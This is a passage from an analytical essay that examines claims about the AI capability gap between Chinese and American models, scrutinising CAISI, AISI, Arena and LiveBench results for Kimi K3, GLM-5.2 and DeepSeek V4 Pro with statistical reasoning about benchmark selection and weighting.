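| 40 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 63% |

So a company that tested 20 benchmarks would have a 42 percent chance of finding at least five on which its weaker model matched or beat the rival. The five best results would show the model ahead by about 2.5 points on average. If the company had named five benchmarks before testing, the chance of matching or beating the rival on all five would have been about 1 in 2,300. Results on real benchmarks are correlated, so successes cluster more than this calculation assumes, but choosing benchmarks after testing still gives the company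 an advantage.

DeepSeek's table includes 13 losses to Opus 4.6, so the company did not publish only its wins. But a milder form of selection can happen without anyone hiding a result. Customers compare models on well-known benchmarks, so companies train their models on the kinds of task those benchmarks contain and then report the scores. A list of popular benchmarks will therefore tend to favour whichever company works hardest on them.

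The usual safeguard is to fix the list of benchmarks in advance and report every result. CAISI says it committed to its suite beforehand and did not choose benchmarks based on the results. That rules out the kind of selection in the table, but an evaluator can still commit in advance to tests it expects a rival to do badly on. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's earlier models lagged most in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI could therefore have predicted roughly how V4 Pro would do on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. It also had a good reason to include such tests, because assessing cyber risk is part of its job.

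CAISI's chart comparing the two studies is also somewhat selective. It sets the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside only those from CAISI's own suite on which V4 Pro lags, so it omits the mathematics results. The ability scores avoid this problem because they use the whole suite.

### How sensitive CAISI's result is

CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight. Cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each count three times as much as any one mathematics test. V4 Pro's three worst benchmarks make up a third of the list but carry half of the weight. Applying CAISI's weights to the published percentages raises V4 Pro's average deficit against Opus 4.6 from 4.8 points to 7.7, and its deficit against GPT-5.5 from 14.4 to 20. Without ARC-AGI-2, the deficit against Opus 4.6 would be 5.3 points. Reasonable changes to the weights alter the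 size of the gap, but V4 Pro stays behind unless CAISI drops or heavily discounts all three of its worst benchmarks.

V4 Pro's 32 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond is also less certain than the other two scores because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks. That score carries a fifth of the total weight.

PortBench has a different problem, which is that keeping its tasks secret prevents models from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of the benchmark. According to its brief account, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. Scores on such a benchmark can depend heavily on which programs it includes. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) introduced a similar public benchmark, which also hides its tests from the models. The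 average pass rate of four AI agents fell from 91.3 percent on projects with fewer than 10,000 lines of code to 15.3 percent on projects with more than 50,000. If PortBench behaves similarly, a different mix of program sizes could shrink or widen the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Chance is a smaller concern. In July CAISI published standard errors of 5.4 points for V4 Pro and 2.6 for GPT-5.5 on PortBench, so the 34-point gap is almost six times its standard error.

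A model's score can also depend on the software that runs it and the amount of text it may process. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6 percent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74 and 79. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limits. But V4 Pro scored about 7 points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's, while Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points lower.

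CAISI limited each SWE-bench task to 500,000 "weighted" tokens. Output tokens count in full, new input counts at 23 percent, and all input, including text the model rereads at each step, counts at a further 2 percent. If a model read an average of 50,000 tokens per step, a run of 500 steps, the most DeepSeek allowed, would use up the whole budget through the 2 percent weighting alone. The budget holds every model to the same limit and reflects the cost of computing. It also penalises models that use more tokens to reach the right answer, so the score partly measures efficiency.

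To check that it was running V4 Pro correctly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score of about 90 percent, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. The match is weaker evidence about the agent tasks, where the two studies differ most, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test with no long sequence of steps. CAISI tested the preview of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek has since replaced with an official release, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*.

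### A government judging a rival

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems among its tasks. A week before CAISI published its V4 Pro results, the White House accused foreign companies of training on the outputs of American models. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes the White House memorandum as saying that the resulting models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", and CAISI's findings closely fitted that message.

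Political control could also affect which evaluations the public sees. In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about press reports that the government had stopped CAISI from publishing some assessments. Khanna (2026) also noted that CAISI had lost two directors since April, one of them after four days. A former State Department official recalled in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce leaders could not decide what to do. If officials choose which reports to release, the published ones are a selected sample, like the benchmarks a company chooses to report. It is unclear whether this would make Chinese models look better or worse.

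The V4 Pro evaluation doesn't read like propaganda. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and published the mathematics scores on which the model beat Opus 4.6. It also found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short hacking tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes many more steps, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such tests, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models. AISI's results are only a partial check on CAISI's, because the UK is an American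 ally and the tests cover only cyber skills. They still support CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was behind in this area, by a margin closer to DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months.

### GLM-5.2 and the same contrast

In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and rated its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at about half the cost. In July CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

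The table gives CAISI's scores in percent. The mathematics row is the average of the same three tests as before.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
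| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | none | 38.1 | 40.7 |

As with V4 Pro, the Chinese model is level in mathematics, close on science questions and far behind on PortBench and the cyber tests. The four models' mathematics averages are within 2 points of one another. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a mathematics prompt that Z.ai supplied and found scores 5 to 10 percent lower without it, a larger difference than the gap between any two of the four averages.

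Since April, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and the abstract reasoning domain from its suite and added ExploitBench, which tests turning known software flaws into working attacks. The suite had also changed earlier, as only four of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking reappeared in the V4 Pro evaluation. CAISI includes results from some older benchmarks in its ability scores, which helps link the scores over time, but part of any change in the measured gap between the two countries may come from the change of tests.

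CAISI also tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions refuse more requests, so the gap for ordinary users could be smaller, particularly on hacking tasks.

The low PortBench scores do not prove that Chinese companies train on public tests, because American models' results also differ between the two benchmarks. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 17 on PortBench. In April, GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 percent on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74 and 44. PortBench may be harder, or it may depend on a skill that public coding tests hardly measure, such as keeping track of a whole program. To find out how much of the gap comes from training on public tasks, an evaluator would need to compare how far each model's score fell between equally difficult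 public and private versions of the same test.

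## Kimi K3: first in web coding, behind in mathematics and cyber tests

GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for only about a month. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish them by 27 July. The same day K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding, the part of web development that produces what visitors see and click on. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

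The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*, which began: "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Its second sentence claimed only that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". The article's main evidence was the front-end result and K3's place above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's general text ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described K3's overall level as "close to" that of the leading closed models.

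Moonshot AI claimed less than Axios did. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), states that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also admits a "noticeable gap in user experience" with both.

Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) left out some of that caution, reporting that Moonshot said K3 "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In Moonshot's post, that phrase describes a single experiment, in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The experiment had four tasks, and some of the programs implement parts of K3's own design, which may have helped K3.

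### The size of the web-coding lead

On the front-end board, developers compare what two models built for the same request and pick the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means it should win about 57 percent of votes between the two, and its 61-point lead over Sol means it should win about 59 percent.

Neither Axios nor The Decoder gave a confidence interval or a number of votes for K3. On Arena's front-end board of 12 February 2026, a model with 1,625 votes had an interval of ±17 points, and models with about 10,000 votes had ±8. If K3's interval was also ±17 and that of Fable 5, which was five weeks older, was ±8, the 95 percent interval for K3's lead would run from about 29 to 67 points, or from 54 to 60 percent of the votes. The lead would still be statistically significant if K3's interval were ±40.

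Picking the best of several versions could have inflated the score. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* calls the 1,679 points "preliminary", the label Arena gives to models that a company tested anonymously before release. If Moonshot had entered ten identical copies with about 1,600 votes each and kept the highest score, chance would have added about 13 points on average. K3 would still lead by 35 points, so this kind of luck can't account for the result. K3 also came first in six of the seven kinds of front-end task that Arena ranks separately, so one lucky category is an unlikely explanation.

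The lead held for at least the following week, with small changes in the scores. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives 1,678 for K3 and 1,634 for Fable 5, a gap of 44 points. Scores from different dates are harder to compare. Arena had Fable 5 at 1,654 on 19 June, and it lost 23 points in a month, about half of K3's lead. Arena's scores are relative, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Fable 5 got worse.

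By November American models were ahead again. On 23 November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led Arena's ranking for web tasks that start from a reference design, with 1,851 points. The best Chinese model, Qwen4-Max, was tenth with 1,775, behind nine American entries, and K3 was outside the top 15. The 76-point gap means Opus 5.5 would get about 61 percent of the votes against Qwen4-Max. This ranking covers only one category, so it does not show how far behind K3 was on the whole board. Moonshot also had a successor to K3 by then, K3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*.

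### Results on other tests

K3 came close to the American models on Arena's general text ranking but did not lead them. In launch week it ranked ninth with 1,486 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 0dev's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Enters Arena.ai Top 10*. 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026) reported that it was eleventh a week later. Both pages are automated news summaries, so their figures are less reliable than the others here.

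Artificial Analysis (2026) tested K3 on professional work. Its GDPval-AA ranks models head to head on tasks from fields such as finance, healthcare and law, and its AA-Briefcase consists of long office projects that the firm keeps private. Results on the hardest mathematics come from FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of expert-level problems. The main source on cyber skills is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the average score of the leading American models on one test. Moonshot updated some of its figures in a later model card, also titled *Kimi K3*.

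| Test | Date (2026) | Kimi K3 | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | 16 July | 1,679 | Fable 5: 1,631; Sol: 1,618 | The Decoder |
| Arena, general text | Late July | 1,485 (11th place) | Claude models, led by Fable 5, in the first six places | 0dev |
| Artificial Analysis index | July | 57 | Fable 5: 60; Sol: 59 | *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* |
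| AA-Briefcase | 16 July | 1,548 | Fable 5: 1,583; Sol: 1,495 | Moonshot AI |
| GDPval-AA | 16 July | 1,668 | Fable 5: 1,760; Sol: 1,748 | Moonshot AI |
| GDPval-AA | 23 July | 1,686 | Fable 5: 1,747; Sol: 1,736 | Moonshot AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July | About 39% | Close to 90% for the best | The Decoder |
| Moonshot's 35 results | 16 July | Ahead of Fable 5 on 12 | Fable 5 ahead on 22, with one tie | Moonshot AI |
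| ExploitBench | 23 July | 32% | 76% on average for the leaders | The Decoder |
| ExploitBench, highest severity level | 23 July | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average for the leaders | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Simulated network attack | 23 July | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 on average for the leaders | UK AISI and CAISI |

At launch, K3 trailed Fable 5 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, almost twice its lead in front-end coding. If the two scales work alike, Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of comparisons on professional work, and K3 would win 57 percent on web pages. Someone who quoted only the GDPval-AA result would have had as good a case that America was ahead as Axios had that the American lead was over.

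The mathematics gap is far larger than chance could explain. Even on a test with only 40 problems, the gap between 39 and 90 percent would have a standard error of about 9 points, so it would be more than five standard errors wide. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed seven on 12 June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), so a comparison has to use scores from the same version.

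Artificial Analysis has also changed its index since July. Its *Kimi K3 (Max)* gives K3 a score of 44, apparently on a newer set of tests. The drop from 57 does not mean that the model got worse.

### Moonshot's own benchmarks

Moonshot's launch table has 35 rows and looks like a broad test of ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 wins for K3 in the table against Opus 4.8, 19 against GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 against Fable 5. These counts support the narrower sentence in Axios, because Opus 4.8 was only 49 days older than K3 and had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

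Five of the benchmarks appear twice, with and without tools such as a Python interpreter, so the 35 rows contain 30 separate tests, three of which Moonshot built itself. The sizes of the gaps are also more informative than the number of wins. On the 33 rows scored from 0 to 100, K3 beat Fable 5 by an average of 1.8 points when it won and trailed by an average of 4.2 when it lost. Overall it was about 2 points behind.

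Two of the 12 wins look doubtful. K3's largest win, 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, came on a version of the test that Moonshot had adjusted for a different graphics chip. According to the Moonshot AI model card, Fable 5 also refused requests on 35 percent of the tasks, and Anthropic's system passed them to the older Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench, K3 led 88.3 to 84.6 in the launch table, but a week later the model card gave Fable 5 a score of 88.0, cutting the lead to 0.3 points.

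The model card has a longer table, with 46 results for both K3 and Fable 5 when paired rows are counted separately. K3 wins 16, loses 29 and ties one. Its share of wins is almost the same as in the first table, so there is no sign that Moonshot picked its original 35 to make K3 look better against Fable 5.

The kinds of test matter more. Of the 35 rows, 12 cover vision, 12 agent work, eight coding and three knowledge. scaling01 pointed out that the rows included no cyber tests and no serious mathematics tests. The rows closest to mathematics are easy for every leading model. On MathVision, K3 scored 94.3, Fable 5 94.8 and Sol 95.8.

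This list is a poor predictor of K3's other results. The gaps between K3 and Fable 5 average about −2 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If FrontierMath Tier 4 were another test of the same kind, K3 should have scored between 9 points behind Fable 5 and 5 points ahead. It scored about 50 points behind the best American models. Adding more vision and office benchmarks would have made the average more precise but the prediction no better, because none of them measures research-level mathematics.

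### Parity for one use and parity overall

A model can therefore be level with the frontier for one use and well behind for another. "Overall" parity depends on how much weight each use gets. Take someone who divides their time between building web pages and writing professional documents, and who wants whichever model gives the better result more often. On the July scores K3 wins 57 percent of comparisons on the web pages and 37 percent on the documents. If w is the share of web work, the two models are equally good for this person when

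57w + 37(1 − w) = 50

which gives w = 0.65. Above that share K3 is the better choice, and below it Fable 5 is. With the GDPval-AA scores from a week later, the break-even share falls to about 56 percent. Both models are the same throughout, and only the mix of work changes.

K3's measured lag also depends on how an index weights its benchmarks. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding tasks carry 58 percent of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, which favors K3. On that index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American models. scaling01 also unofficially estimated K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives more credit for hard tests that separate strong models. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2, against 160 for Fable 5. On that scale, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The estimate was preliminary, made within days of the launch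 from a small number of benchmarks.

### The cyber tests and a claim in the other direction

K3's cyber results were much worse than its coding results. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76 percent, and it did not reach the highest severity level in any of 41 tasks. On a simulated company network, it got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2.

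Although K3 scored 0 out of 41, it might still be able to reach that level occasionally. Its true success rate could be as high as about 7 percent, since at that rate the chance of 41 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.07)⁴¹, or about 5 percent. The leaders scored 20 out of 41, or 49 percent, so the gap on these tasks is too large to be explained by chance.

The evidence is weaker for hacking in general. All 41 tasks involve V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and results on such similar tasks are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the 41 tasks would carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and eight failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30 percent.

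The network results are based on ten attempts per model. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. The difference between one success and seven is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the difference between one and six falls just short.

These figures are weak evidence that the United States leads in AI generally, especially since K3 had ranked first in the world at building web pages a week earlier. But the way they were presented makes them easy to misread. UK AISI and CAISI include a chart of American and Chinese models over time, with a caption that describes "aggregate capabilities" and omits the word "cyber". The text says that the chart covers only cyber skills and that K3's position comes from ExploitBench alone, while other models' positions draw on more tests. The Decoder discussed the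 chart under a heading about Chinese models that "still trail U.S. models", which also omits "cyber". Anyone who used the caption or the heading to compare the two countries would be judging the newest Chinese model on 41 tasks in one browser component.

There is better evidence for a general American lead in July 2026. K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and was far behind them on FrontierMath, and Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed them overall.

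The cyber assessment and Moonshot's table also differ in whether the American models' safeguards were on. UK AISI and CAISI switched them off, as CAISI had done when it tested GLM-5.2. Moonshot tested Fable 5 as customers get it, with refusals and the fallback to Opus 4.8. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, which includes security tasks, Fable 5 fell back or refused on 14 of 80 tasks and still beat K3.

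### Why K3's abilities were uneven

Three explanations circulated after the launch: Moonshot's training priorities, copying from American models, and computing power.

The best-documented explanation is that Moonshot trained K3 for particular kinds of work. Its launch post says that the training "places particular emphasis on long-horizon, challenging tasks". It also says that K3 is good at combining software engineering with visual reasoning, for example by taking screenshots of what it has built and improving the result. That skill would help a model win votes on web pages. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th on the front-end board, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*, so the improvement there was large. There is less evidence that Moonshot neglected mathematics or hacking. The post doesn't say so, and its table might lack such tests because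 they were a low priority or because Moonshot left out results it did not like.

The most politically significant explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve K3. Axios had already reported that Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data. Neither article describes evidence about K3 that outsiders could check.

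The Decoder went further and argued that distillation could explain why K3 is strong in some areas and weak in others. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few good examples of hacking but many of programming and office work. This could explain the cyber results, but Moonshot may simply have put little effort into hacking. The mathematics gap is harder to explain this way, because K3 was about 50 points behind there and Anthropic has no comparable reason to block difficult mathematics. Fable 5 had also been out for only 37 days when K3 launched, which is long enough to affect the last stages of training but probably not most of it, although Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models too.

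Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI releases closely, wrote in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* that distillation was "clearly part of the story" but "nothing close to the whole story". scaling01 also thought distillation accounted for some of the recent Chinese gains and could not say how much. Both opinions are informed, but neither writer had access to Moonshot's training data.

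Computing power explains K3's general level better than its uneven results across fields. K3 has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and larger models usually score higher. Mowshowitz thought that K3's practical performance, after allowing for its unusually good benchmark results, was roughly what he would expect from a model of its size. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export rules restrict. Even if that is true, having more or less computing power would tend to move scores in every field in the same direction. It would produce uneven results only if Moonshot used most of it on certain skills, in which case the company's priorities would again be the explanation.

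### Who could have treated K3 as an equal

In July 2026, a developer who wanted attractive web pages had good reason to consider K3 at least as good as any American model. The case was weaker for other programming. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, K3 scored 67.5, compared with 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for Sol. Moonshot also warned that K3's output could become unstable if a developer switched to it from another model mid-session.

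Whether K3 has caught up in office work depends on the task and the rival. K3 came first on Artificial Analysis's test of automated business workflows, with 53 percent. On AA-Briefcase it was 53 points ahead of Sol and 35 behind Fable 5, which implies that Fable 5's work would be better than K3's about 55 percent of the time. Many buyers would accept that as parity, but fewer would accept the gap on GDPval-AA, where the figure for Fable 5 is 59 to 63 percent.

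K3 answered 46 percent of Artificial Analysis's knowledge questions correctly, up from 33 percent for the previous Kimi model. But when K3 didn't get a question right, it gave a false answer 51 percent of the time instead of declining, up from 39 percent.

Price could decide the choice for some of these users. Axios argued that companies might prefer a model near the frontier that cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts the average cost of a task on the Artificial Analysis index at $0.95 for K3, $1.04 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. Sol therefore cost only 9 cents more per task than K3, and it scored 2 points higher on the index. Organisations that needed to run the model on their own machines had no American model of this strength to choose, since Fable 5 and Sol were closed. To run K3, they needed a lot of equipment, as Moonshot recommends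 at least 64 accelerator chips.

K3 was less useful than the leading models to researchers who wanted help with very hard mathematics. The American models were also clearly more capable in security work, but their public versions refuse many requests that K3 accepts. A security tester with a legitimate job might therefore have got further with K3 than with Fable 5. The UK-US assessment can't show whether this is true, because it was run with those refusals switched off.

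## The shrinking LiveBench gap between China and the United States

Around the time of K3's launch, newspapers also began to report the American lead as a single, shrinking percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap between the two countries' best models at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. These figures are based on one leaderboard, LiveBench.

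### How LiveBench produces a score

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) designed *LiveBench* to test models on questions they were unlikely to have seen in training. They drew the questions from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, news articles and public datasets. A program can check every answer, so scores don't depend on the preferences of voters or AI judges. A model earns between 0 and 1 on each question. Question scores are averaged within each task, task scores within each category, and category scores to give the overall score. The 2024 version had 1,000 questions in six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. By early 2026, LiveBench also had a category for agentic coding, meaning programming jobs that take many steps.

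White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so a gap measured in May and one measured in September may be based on different questions. Epoch AI points out that scores are comparable within a single release of the benchmark, because each release has its own fixed set of tasks.

In October the best Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 81.1 points, and Anthropic's best model led with 83.4. The gap is 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of the leader's score. LiveBench has a true zero, so this percentage means more than the AI Index's 2.7 percent on Arena. The percentage still depends on whether one counts right answers or wrong ones. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14 percent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost.

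Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as scores rise. Claude Opus 4.5 led LiveBench early in 2026 with 76.2 points, according to the news site Aigazine. A 15 percent gap at that time would put the best Chinese model at about 65, so Claude's odds of a right answer would be about 1.7 times the Chinese model's. If both countries' models then improved on the same questions until the leader reached 83.4, with the ratio of their odds unchanged, the gap would fall to about 11 percent without any catching up. A fall to 3 percent is much larger, so Chinese models probably did gain ground on this kind of question.

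Chance could explain the final gap of 2.3 points. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +6. That is too wide to establish either that the American model leads or that the two models are within 3 points of each other. If the leader scored around 80, the fall from 9 to 6 percent in one month was also only about 2.4 points.

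### Which models were on the list

News reports name only some of the models behind these percentages. The table combines them with Aigazine's list. For October, it uses 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article published on the Chinese portal Phoenix whose headline means "Latest report: US AI lead over China falls to 3%, a record low".

| Period | Reported gap | American models | Chinese models |
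|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 15% | Claude Opus 4.5 (76.2), then seven more from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | None in the first eight places |
| May | 9% | Not named | Not named |
| June | 6% | Not named | Two in the ranking, with GLM-5.2 credited for the change |
| September to October | 3% | An Anthropic model (83.4) | V4.1 Flash (81.1) in sixth place, and three in the top 15 |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the May figure must refer to an older Chinese model. K3 came out in July, so it can't have affected the June figure. Bloomberg Intelligence's report on that figure cited K3 only as a sign that GLM-5.2's success was not a one-off.

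The American side of the June figure is harder to check. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reported that an export restriction had halted Anthropic's activities for two weeks, after which the company could release its Mythos 5 model only to certain federal bodies. If LiveBench's team had no access to Mythos 5, the 6 percent was only the gap to the best American model they could test. For comparison, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Mythos Preview by 14.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 by 11.8 on SWE-bench Verified, so leaving out Mythos Preview would have made the measured gap 2.5 points smaller.

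Missing Chinese models would have the opposite effect. White and colleagues planned to keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard, with about two versions per model family, and China has more model makers than a list that size can easily cover.

### Comparing countries by their best model

The gap between the two countries is the difference between their highest scores, so a single release can change it. GLM-5.2 raised the best open-weight score on the Artificial Analysis index from 44 to 51, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). American releases can reverse such gains just as quickly. K3 ranked third on the same firm's index in July and ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

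The highest of several scores also tends to be too high, as with the best of Meta's many Llama versions, and the error grows with the number of entries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, whereas the American frontier consists largely of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If ten Chinese companies and three American ones had equally good models, each with a standard error of 1.2 points, the best of the ten scores would be about 1.8 points too high on average and the best of the three about 1.0. China would then appear to lead by 0.8 points, a third of the gap reported in October.

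The number of companies is a poor measure of how many models were entered, however. Of the eight leading models on Aigazine's list, four came from OpenAI, two from Google and two from Anthropic. American companies also had several chances each at a high score, so it is unclear which country benefited more from chance.

If companies differ in real ability, having more of them also gives a country a real advantage. Suppose true scores vary between companies with a standard deviation of 3 points around the same average in both countries. The best of ten companies would then be about 2 points better than the best of three. A buyer who can choose any model benefits from that advantage, but it does not mean the typical Chinese company is ahead.

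Gul expects different Chinese companies to lead in different skills. If they do, a country's single best model is a poor summary of what its models can do. For example, one Chinese model might score 85 in coding and 75 in mathematics, another 75 in coding and 85 in mathematics, and an American model 83 in both. The United States would then lead by 3 points on average score, 83 to 80, but the best Chinese model in each skill would beat the American model by 2 points.

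### What the average hides

LiveBench's overall score weights every category equally, though a model's results can differ widely between them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.5 in mathematics and 63.3 in agentic coding. If there are seven categories, a model that trails by 2.3 points overall could be trailing by 2.3 points in each, or by about 16 points in one while tying in the rest. In the second case, the two models would not be close for a customer who needed only that skill.

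The gap may have been uneven in this way in June. GLM-5.2 led a global ranking for agentic coding that month, while the overall gap was 6 percent. If it was also the best Chinese model overall, it must have trailed by more than that in other categories.

YongKyung Oh's *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on "state of the art" claims, compared every pair of the top 20 models across LiveBench's 21 tasks as of December 2025. The higher-scoring model had a statistically significant lead in only 49 percent of pairs, and in 39 percent it won at most three-fifths of the tasks. LiveBench's rankings were still more stable than those of most of the ten benchmarks in the paper.

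LiveBench's average leaves out some skills. In 2024 the benchmark had no tasks in languages other than English, and it gave models one attempt at each question, without a conversation. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks but are weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. If he is right, a test of English questions could understate how well Chinese models work for users in China and overstate how well they handle complex agent work.

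### From a score gap to a lag in months

A gap in points is hard to picture, so analysts often convert it into time. Imagine a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, and one rising line for the best model of each country. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is how long ago the leading country had the score that the follower has now. If the leader's line is straight,

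lag = gap in points / points the frontier gains per month

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5 and about level with a model eight months older, which implies that the American frontier had gained about 57.5 points a month. If it had gained 115 a month, the same 460-point gap between the same two models would have equaled a lag of four months.

A gap in points can therefore widen while the lag in time shrinks. Suppose a follower is 10 points behind a frontier that gains 2 points a month, which is a five-month lag. Later it is 15 points behind, but the frontier now gains 5 points a month, so the lag is only three months. Newspapers could correctly report either that the United States had pulled further ahead or that China was catching up.

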